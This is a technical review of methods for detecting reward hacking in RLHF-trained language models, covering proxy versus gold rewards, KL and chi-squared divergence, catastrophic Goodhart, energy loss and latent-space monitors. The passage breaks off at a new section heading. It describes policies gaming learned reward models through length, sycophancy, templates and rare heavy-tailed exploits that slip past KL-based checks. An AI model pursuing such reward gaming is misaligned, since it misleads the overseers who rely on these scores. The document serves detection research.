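# Detecting reward hacking in learned reward models with information-theoretic and latent-space methods

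## Reward models, reward hacking and what a detector has to separate

Reward hacking occurs when the score a language model is trained to maximize keeps rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. Here, the score comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train to imitate human judgements of quality. The imitation is imperfect, and long training against the reward model tends to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Some papers call this overoptimization.

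A healthy run and a hacked run can produce the same log because the score rises in both. Researchers have therefore looked for other signals. Some use quantities from information theory to measure how far the model has drifted, while others examine the internal activations of the language model or the reward model.

### The three training stages

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3.

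In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The result is called the SFT model. In the second stage, labelers ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those rankings. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and answers about 31,000 prompts that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most implementations also subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts away from the SFT model.

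This works up to a point. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A detector that treats every gain in reward as suspicious would have wrongly flagged that training run.

The second stage normally uses the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise choice, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss for one labelled pair is

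loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give log 2, or about 0.693, and, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, the loss approaches zero as the gap in favour of the chosen response widens.

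*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that preference labels determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have produced the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A raw reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and no fixed threshold can identify a suspiciously high score.

### Why reward models pick up artifacts

The free constant doesn't affect how answers to one prompt are ranked. A more serious problem is that the labels don't determine which features of a response the score should depend on. Suppose the more accurate answer in a dataset is always the longer one too. A reward model that measures accuracy and one that counts words would both fit the labels perfectly. The loss can't favour the accuracy model unless the dataset also includes comparisons in which a longer, wrong answer loses to a shorter, accurate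 one.

Real preference data show a weaker bias toward surface features. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public arena for comparing language models, warns that some voters may not read both responses carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted such features in 2,500 examples from Skywork, a preference collection used to train many open reward models. Annotators chose the response with list-style structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

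They then rewrote responses to amplify one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while holding the rest roughly constant, and compared reward models with people on the resulting pairs. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with human choices. So the reward model had turned a mild regularity in its training data into a preference that people did not share when shown the feature in isolation. The human sample was small, with 100 pairs per feature and three judgements each. The results also varied by feature. The reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% of the time for list structure. People do often like lists, so it is not always clear whether a feature is an artifact or a real virtue.

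Eisenstein and colleagues tested how fully the labels determine a reward model by training 25 models per task on the same data, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest scale, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the models widened the disagreement further. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave on the text that a policy produces after training against it.

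### When the two scores part

To observe reward hacking one needs a second opinion. The literature calls the score under optimization the proxy reward and the true preference it stands in for the gold reward. Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated the gold reward with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, on which they trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. (They also fitted curves to gold reward as a function of drift from the starting policy.)

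The pattern has held up in newer systems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on medical questions. Their proxy was a cheap language model that checked each answer against a list of criteria, rather than a Bradley-Terry reward model. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another family graded the same answers on a separate benchmark to give the gold score. This score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined modestly to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

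Yang and colleagues argue that a gold judge that is simply harsher than the proxy cannot explain why the gold curve falls while the proxy curve rises, because a constant bias only shifts a whole curve up or down. They are right about constant bias, but they concede that the gold judge's errors might change as the policy's style changes. They check for this indirectly, using the criteria that the proxy credited wrongly and a drift in the outputs towards templates. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) is even more cautious. In one of its runs, the proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper calls this a divergence from a reference, not a proven decline in quality as people would judge it.

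The caution is warranted because a simulated gold reward is itself a stand-in. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), two gold reward models agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 test pairs, and two language-model judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4%. The gold reward's preference is therefore open to dispute on roughly one pair in seven, even before any detector is applied.

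A proxy that ranks ordinary answers well can still mislead a policy by overrating a rare, bad answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 (illustrative numbers, not the paper's), the proxy rewards are 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64. The proxy correctly ranks A above B, which together make up 98% of the starting policy's answers, but it gives the highest reward to C.

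At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization for reward.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
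| λ = 0.01 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Moderate optimization mostly moves probability from B to A, and both rewards rise. Hard optimization moves probability to C, and the gold reward collapses while the proxy reward reaches its maximum.

The outcome depends on where the proxy's errors are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that are wrong in different regions and finds that errors among the highest-scoring responses seem tolerable at first but ruin the policy as it drifts further. A proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly, and misgrades most of the rest, still does nearly as well as possible at moderate drift. True reward also doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which gives every response the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly.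 The paper also lists other possible curves, including steady improvement and immediate decline, so a detector designed to recognize only one curve will miss some failures.

### The quantities that detectors measure

Four notions recur in what follows. The units are nats, which come from using natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is, as the average of −log p over its outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. In the three-answer example, the policy's entropy starts at 0.78 and falls to 0.61 under moderate optimization and 0.22 under hard optimization. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the unprotected policy similarly collapsed into low-entropy, template-like responses late in training. But entropy also fell earlier, while the policy was still improving.

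*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and its SFT starting point, it is the average of log(π(y)/π_SFT(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly when the policy often produces responses that the SFT model almost never produces. In the example, it is 0.29 nats after moderate optimization and 3.51 nats after hard optimization, and answer C accounts for nearly all of the second figure. For comparison, drawing n samples and keeping the one with the highest reward gives a KL divergence of at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for 16 samples. KL divergence does not measure quality, and Gao and colleagues observe that a policy can change in ways that raise it without altering either reward.

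*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If only one response in each pair has a list, and the list is equally likely to be in the first or second response, the uncertainty about which response the annotator chose is 0.69 nats before seeing the pair. Knowing which response has the list, and that annotators choose it 65.5% of the time, reduces the uncertainty to 0.64 nats. The mutual information between list position and label is therefore about 0.05 nats. The same calculation for jargon, where the figure is 54.4%, gives about 0.004 nats. Both values are small but nonzero, so a training method that keeps information that predicts the label may keep this information too.

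A *latent representation* is the vector of internal activations from which a network computes its output. In the small reward model of *OR Else*, this vector has 2,048 numbers, which a further short network reduces to one score. The vector can reveal differences between responses that the score hides. Suppose it had only two numbers, the first for accuracy and the second for length, and the score were the first plus half the second. Responses at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 1.0) would both score 1.0, even though their vectors are far apart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), centres its account on this loss of detail, in which compressing many human criteria into one number gives quite different behaviours the same reward.

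The dimensions of real activations are not labelled, so only an experiment can show whether hacked responses occupy a separate region. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows one suggestive case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy's hidden states on eight over-optimized responses differed visibly from those on eight normal ones. Sixteen responses from one failure are enough to motivate a method but not to validate it.

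### What a detector has to tell apart

Most of the signals just described measure change relative to the SFT model, but not whether the change was good. Combining these two distinctions gives four situations. For a single response, "risen" means higher than what the SFT model would typically have earned on the same prompt.

| | Gold reward has risen | Gold reward has not risen |
|---|---|---|
| **Response has moved away from SFT behaviour** | Legitimate improvement. A flag here is a false alarm. | Reward hacking, if the proxy reward went up. If the proxy fell too, ordinary damage from training. |
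| **Response still resembles SFT output** | A small or well-aimed improvement. No flag needed. | Either nothing has changed, or the policy exploits something the SFT model already did. A distance measure misses the second case. |

A detector has to separate the table's columns, but a measure of distance separates its rows. Distance can still be useful if most responses that move far are hacked, but that is an empirical claim about particular runs, and each method needs evidence for it. The upper left cell gives a reason for doubt, since reinforcement learning is meant to move the policy away from the SFT model. Eisenstein and colleagues say that divergence is desirable wherever one can be confident that it improves the reward. The lower right cell is also a concern, because Wang and colleagues note that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little increase in KL divergence.

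Detectors also differ in scope. Response-level detectors flag individual answers that look hacked, while run-level detectors raise an alarm when the policy as a whole appears to have gone wrong at a given checkpoint. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines one of each. Its response-level test flags a response if it is an outlier among SFT responses in the reward model's latent space, with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. The share of flagged responses, called MOP, is the run's severity score. If the test's statistical assumptions hold, about 10 in 1,000 ordinary SFT responses will be flagged by chance, so a reading of 200 in 1,000 is a clear sign that the policy's outputs have shifted.

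Identifying individual hacked responses is much harder than detecting hacking at the level of a training run. Suppose 2% of responses are hacked, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags 18 hacked and 49 unhacked ones, so nearly three in four flags are wrong. The same detector may still work well as a run-level alarm, because a jump from 67 flags to 400 is informative even if nobody can tell which flags are correct. A detector therefore needs to be tested separately for each use.

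Detecting reward hacking is also different from preventing it, though the same papers often offer both. Yang and colleagues reduce hacking by randomly dropping some grading criteria at each step, but their method doesn't identify hacked responses. At best, it reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. Miao and colleagues propose a new reward model, a training penalty and the MOP score together. If the resulting policy wins more comparisons, that is evidence for the reward model and the penalty, but almost no evidence about whether MOP can tell exploitation from improvement. Using a detector as a penalty also puts the policy under pressure to lower the detector's reading, whether or not that reduces hacking.

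A useful detector must not raise an alarm during legitimate improvement, even when that improvement is rapid. An evaluation that includes only hacked runs cannot test this. The detector also has to warn early. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the gold score peaked near step 240 of 600, so an alarm at step 260 would have let the developers keep roughly the best model, while an alarm at step 580 would have come after about 340 steps of wasted training.

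A detector also has to work without the gold reward. Yang and colleagues used their gold judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much as the proxy, and Miao and colleagues had no gold score at all in their main experiments. If the gold reward were available for every response, one could train on it and the problem would largely disappear. A detector must therefore assume some link between what it can measure and hacking, for instance that hacked responses are outliers. Experiments can check whether such an assumption holds in a given run, but whether any can hold in general is a formal question.

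## Indicators measured on the policy: KL divergence and energy loss

The indicators measured on the policy, KL divergence and energy loss, take the least computation, and neither requires a gold reward. Most RLHF code already computes the KL divergence from the SFT model for the drift penalty, so plotting it takes no extra computation. Energy loss is a newer indicator that needs only the activations around the policy's last layer.

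### Estimating KL divergence

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it, and the log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. To estimate KL divergence, one samples responses from the policy, runs each through both models, and averages

log π(y|x) − log π_SFT(y|x) = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_SFT(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the policy gives the four tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the SFT model gives them 0.25, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The log ratios are 0.69, 0, 1.10 and 0, so this response contributes 1.79 nats. A response that the policy now favours less than the SFT model did contributes a negative amount, although the true KL divergence is never negative.

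Using the full next-token distribution at each position, instead of only the sampled token, gives a less noisy estimate of the KL divergence. This works because the KL divergence between two distributions over complete responses is the sum of the divergences at each token. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this fact in one of its proofs. Because the divergences add up, long responses accumulate more KL than short ones. A total of 20 nats over 400 tokens is only 0.05 nats per token, so a logged figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a total or a per-token average.

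Sampling can miss rare behaviour. If the policy uses an exploit in one in 1,000 responses, a batch of 256 responses has a 77% chance of containing no example of it.

### Gold reward as a function of KL

Gao and colleagues fitted their curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the initial and the optimized policy. For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, they found

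R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold reward relative to the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α sets how quickly gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. Both depend on the optimization method, the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point.

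Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning points. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd. With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to roughly 150 samples. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, reinforcement learning peaks at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats:

| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 4 | 20 | 57 | 148 |
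|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Gao and colleagues trace the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Some of the proxy's error is noise, and selecting on noise makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward but does not make it fall. They attribute falls in gold reward mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where a learned regularity such as "longer is better" is no longer true.

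The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula, so the exact form of the relationship is still uncertain.

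These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, the highest in the sample. The proxy score rose at each step. KL can describe a run, but it is of very little use for identifying which of the run's answers are hacked.

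### Why no KL value can serve as an alarm

A developer who knew α and β could stop optimizing at the turning point. But estimating them requires gold scores, which a detector is supposed to do without, and small errors in the estimates can shift the turning point a lot. In the reinforcement learning example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the turning point from 20 nats to 35.

KL values from one setup don't transfer to another either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare methods. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold reward at a given KL. The penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier, though they warn that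 this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

The safe amount of drift also depends on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model optimization as choosing among responses whose gold rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

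σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of preference comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. Their advice is to let K grow with log(pM). A hundredfold increase in data, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, would then justify only about 4.6 more nats.

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, peak gold reward followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. Log M reached 0.990, so this experiment can't distinguish the two logarithmic forms, although √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

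Even with a perfectly calibrated budget, KL measures only how far the policy has shifted, not whether its answers have improved. In the three-answer example from the previous section, hard optimization moved the policy to answer C, with a KL divergence of 3.51 nats, and the mean gold reward fell from 0.74 to 0.43. If the true qualities of A and C were swapped, so that C was the best answer, the same shift would raise the mean gold reward from 0.51 to 0.87. The KL divergence would still be 3.51 nats, because it depends only on the probabilities, which the swap doesn't change.

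Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their model, a KL divergence of K nats limits the gain in gold reward to σ√(2K). The same argument applied to the negative of the reward gives the same limit on the loss. At 2 nats, therefore, average gold reward has risen or fallen by at most two standard deviations. KL divergence can rule out large changes, but it doesn't show whether the policy has improved or collapsed.

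### Rare exploits with almost no KL

The limit of σ√(2K) relies on Gaussian rewards, for which extreme values are very rare. Kwa and colleagues study the case where the proxy's errors include rare but enormous overestimates. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

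Their main theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the start. To prove this, they raise the probability of responses with reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Those responses add at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

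The table shows this calculation for c = 1 with two example distributions, one with a heavy tail, P(t) = t⁻³, and one with a light tail, P(t) = e⁻ᵗ. The mean proxy reward rises by at least about 1 in every case.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it after optimization | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

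In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves exactly like its starting point except in one response out of 10,000, which earns a huge reward. If V is light-tailed, true utility ends up no higher than at the start, and a low KL divergence would not reveal the problem. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

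The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to grow together during ordinary penalized training. They also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises true utility without bound.

That result depends heavily on the error being independent of V. In one of their counterexamples, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy's error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. The error varies only for responses with V between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero for the rest. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards then never raises the average V above about 1, because a mediocre response with a large error is easier to find than an excellent one.

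To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores were close to normally distributed, but its scores on random token sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence from this search in 1% of its responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its mean reward by less than 0.03. Such a small gain for that much divergence suggests light tails, but no search can cover all possible sequences.

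If errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, gold reward should keep rising, but it fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that errors and utility are not independent, since whatever earns an undeserved reward may also make the answer worse. If they are right, the realistic danger is ordinary reward hacking at visible levels of KL, where KL shows that the policy has changed but not whether its answers have improved.

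### Chi-squared divergence and correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds an assumption about the proxy that provides some information about direction. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the SFT model. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earned. The three-answer proxy is r-correlated with r = 0.85, but optimizing it hard still leads to reward hacking.

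They recommend replacing KL with chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of π(y)/π_SFT(y) over the policy's responses, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, so it rises far more when the policy gives responses that the SFT model almost never produced. In the three-answer example, KL grows 12-fold between moderate and hard optimization, from 0.29 to 3.51, while chi-squared grows 80-fold, from 0.54 to 43. For the heavy-tailed exploit used once in 10,000 responses, KL is 0.002 and chi-squared is about 10,000.

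Laidlaw and colleagues show that subtracting a chi-squared penalty from the proxy reward gives a provable lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a better-correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty. The reasoning is short when applied to whole responses. Under the SFT model, the standardized true reward equals r times the standardized proxy reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can shift the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Therefore

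gain in true reward ≥ r × (gain in proxy reward) − √((1 − r²)χ²),

with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the SFT model. For the moderately optimized policy, the right side is +0.23, so the formula certifies a real improvement. (The actual gain is about 0.56.) For the heavily optimized policy it is −2.1, close to the actual change of −2.0.

This guarantee is more than KL alone can provide, and it needs gold labels only for a sample of SFT responses, to estimate r. But it quickly stops being useful as KL grows. Chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so a KL of 20 nats implies a chi-squared divergence of at least about 485 million. With r = 0.85, the formula would then subtract more than 11,000 standard deviations from the proxy gain. A language model that has moved far enough from the SFT model to be of interest will therefore fail this test whether or not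 it has improved.

Laidlaw and colleagues evaluated chi-squared divergence as a training penalty, not as a way to detect reward hacking. They also applied it to occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that a policy visits, because a small change in an action can lead to very different situations later. They estimated the divergence with a discriminator network. Across traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, penalties on occupancy measures gave better true reward than penalties on action probabilities, and chi-squared tended to be less sensitive than KL to the penalty's weight.

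### Energy loss in the final layer

KL and chi-squared compare output probabilities. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look for hacking inside the policy instead. They define the energy of a hidden state as its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The energy loss of a layer is

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁,

where h_in and h_out are the hidden states entering and leaving it. A layer that turns (3, −2, 1) into (1, −1, 0.5) has an energy loss of 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. For a response, they average over its tokens. They concentrate on the final layer, whose behaviour was the most consistent across models.

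They claim that final-layer energy loss rises gradually during reinforcement learning and that an excessive rise indicates hacking. They tested this on Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. For dialogue, they trained the reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, and evaluated on test prompts from the same collection and from AlpacaFarm. For summarization, they used Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of posts with short summaries.

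GPT-4 labelled dialogue responses as hacked or normal using a list of known hacking behaviours, because no gold score was available. Miao and colleagues report over 95% agreement between these labels and human judgement. In their histograms, energy loss is lowest for SFT responses, higher for normal responses from the trained policy, and highest for hacked responses.

This comparison suits the question better than a KL curve because the hacked and normal responses come from the same trained policy. However, "normal" means only that GPT-4 found none of the listed behaviours, which doesn't show that the response improved. The definition also doesn't include a threshold for "excessive", and energy loss rises steadily from the start of training, so a rise alone can't be used to detect hacking. The summarization results are weaker evidence because GPT-4 could not reliably identify hacked summaries.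 Their labels came instead from InfoRM, Miao's earlier method, which flags outliers in a reward model's latent space. Agreement with those labels shows only that the two detectors flag similar responses, and both could be wrong.

### The bound on mutual information

Miao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the pattern. A hacked response often follows a template that the reward model likes and has little to do with the prompt, so the mutual information between prompt and response should be low. Their theorem states that

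I(X;Y) ≤ E[(ΔE(X) + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²),

where X is the prompt, Y is the response, σ is a positive constant, and α is the average norm leaving the layer minus the average norm entering it. They conclude that while energy loss is below −α, increasing it lowers the ceiling on mutual information. Above −α, more energy loss raises the ceiling, and they leave its effect on relevance as an open question.

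However, −α is defined as the average energy loss, so the squared term is the variance of energy loss across prompts and doesn't depend on the average. If three prompts have energy losses of 10, 12 and 14, and training raises them to 15, 17 and 19, the bound doesn't change. Fixing α at its value for the SFT model would avoid this, but trained policies have higher energy loss than the SFT model. They would mostly be above the threshold, where more energy loss loosens the bound.

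The proof also has a gap. One step cites Jensen's inequality to replace the average incoming norm with each state's own incoming norm. That would be valid if incoming and outgoing norms were independent, but a layer computes its output from its input. If a layer lowers every norm by exactly 5, the variance is zero, and with σ = 1 the theorem caps mutual information at 0.92 nats. But a model that gives a different answer to each of 1,000 equally likely prompts has 6.9 nats of mutual information.

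Miao and colleagues' second theorem bounds mutual information by the average squared outgoing norm. They motivate it by observing that energy loss rises mostly because the outgoing norm shrinks. The proof again derives a bound using the norm's variance, then loosens it by replacing the variance with the larger average squared norm. The norm's level enters the bound only at this last step.

The link between energy loss and a response's relevance to its prompt has better support from experiments than from theory. For three of the models, Miao and colleagues measured how much harder a response becomes to predict when the prompt is removed. By this measure, responses with very high energy loss depended less on their prompts.

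Even with a correct bound, false alarms would be possible. Lowering the upper bound on mutual information from 10 nats to 8 doesn't change its actual value if that is 3, and low mutual information isn't always bad. A policy that learns to give one standard refusal to every request for weapon instructions has reduced the mutual information on those prompts to zero, and its developers may well want that. Using a house format for answers, or asking for missing details in the same words each time, also lowers mutual information. Miao and colleagues count excessive caution as a hacking behaviour too, so the same refusal could be an improvement on one prompt and an exploit on another.

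Energy loss could also rise with no change in behaviour. Llama-style models normalize the hidden state after the last layer, before converting it to token probabilities. If one measures the norm before that step, shrinking every final hidden state by the same factor raises energy loss but leaves the output practically unchanged. A run with confirmed improvement and no hacking would be a good way to check whether reinforcement learning shrinks hidden states enough to matter.

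### Energy loss as a training penalty

EPPO (energy loss-aware PPO) turns the indicator into a penalty. Before training, it computes and stores the SFT model's energy loss for each prompt. During training, it takes the absolute difference between the policy's energy loss and the stored value, multiplies it by a chosen weight η, and subtracts the result from the reward. If the reward is 2.0, the two energy losses are 55 and 40, and η is 0.05, the policy receives 1.25. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty doesn't directly limit which words the policy uses.

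GPT-4 compared EPPO's responses with those of other methods, judging each pair in both orders. The figures are percentages of wins, ties and losses for EPPO.

| Opponent (policy model) | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (Llama3-8B) | 76 / 17 / 7 | 78 / 12 / 10 | 68 / 20 / 12 | 66 / 21 / 13 |
| PPO with KL penalty (Llama3-8B) | 59 / 30 / 11 | 46 / 33 / 21 | 51 / 29 / 20 | 57 / 25 / 18 |
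| PPO with KL penalty (Mistral-7B) | 38 / 36 / 26 | 36 / 30 / 34 | 41 / 38 / 21 | 49 / 30 / 21 |
| PPO with InfoRM reward model (Llama3-8B) | 40 / 39 / 21 | 48 / 32 / 20 | 39 / 36 / 25 | 38 / 37 / 25 |

EPPO clearly outperformed PPO without a penalty. It also outperformed PPO with a KL penalty, by a large margin on Llama3-8B but only slightly for Mistral-7B on harmlessness prompts. During training, the win rate of plain PPO rose and then dropped sharply. The KL penalty prevented the drop but also limited the gains, much as early stopping would. EPPO kept improving for longer, and the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked almost disappeared from the histograms.

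These results support the penalty reasonably well but the detector only indirectly, since holding any quantity close to its SFT value restrains the policy to some degree. EPPO's advantage over the KL penalty does suggest that the energy loss penalty restrains the policy more usefully. Miao and colleagues attribute this partly to entropy, arguing that EPPO keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too similar. Their argument uses the same bound and also assumes that the prompt fully determines the response, which isn't true of a policy that samples its answers.

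### Learned monitors on policy activations

Energy loss reduces thousands of activations to a single statistic chosen in advance, whereas a learned monitor can use more of the information in them. One design uses a sparse autoencoder to convert the policy's activations into a small set of active features, then trains a classifier on those features to estimate whether a response is hacked. Because the policy produces these activations as it generates a response, such a monitor could run throughout training or after deployment. In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly divide detection methods into monitoring during training, safeguards at inference time and audits afterwards.

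Unlike KL divergence, a classifier can learn to distinguish good changes from bad ones, because it is trained on labelled examples of both. If the good examples are mostly SFT responses, the classifier can score well by recognizing any output of a heavily trained policy, and it will then flag improvements as well as exploitation. The good examples therefore need to include responses that reinforcement learning has changed a great deal and made better. The hacked examples also need to be varied, because a monitor trained only on policies that learned to apologize, as in the 16-response comparison described earlier, may have no feature for fabricated citations.

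The policy's activations also shift as training updates its weights, so features and thresholds fitted at one checkpoint may not apply a few hundred steps later. The reward model usually stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so its latent space provides a more stable basis for comparing responses from early and late in training.

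## Training a reward model with an information bottleneck

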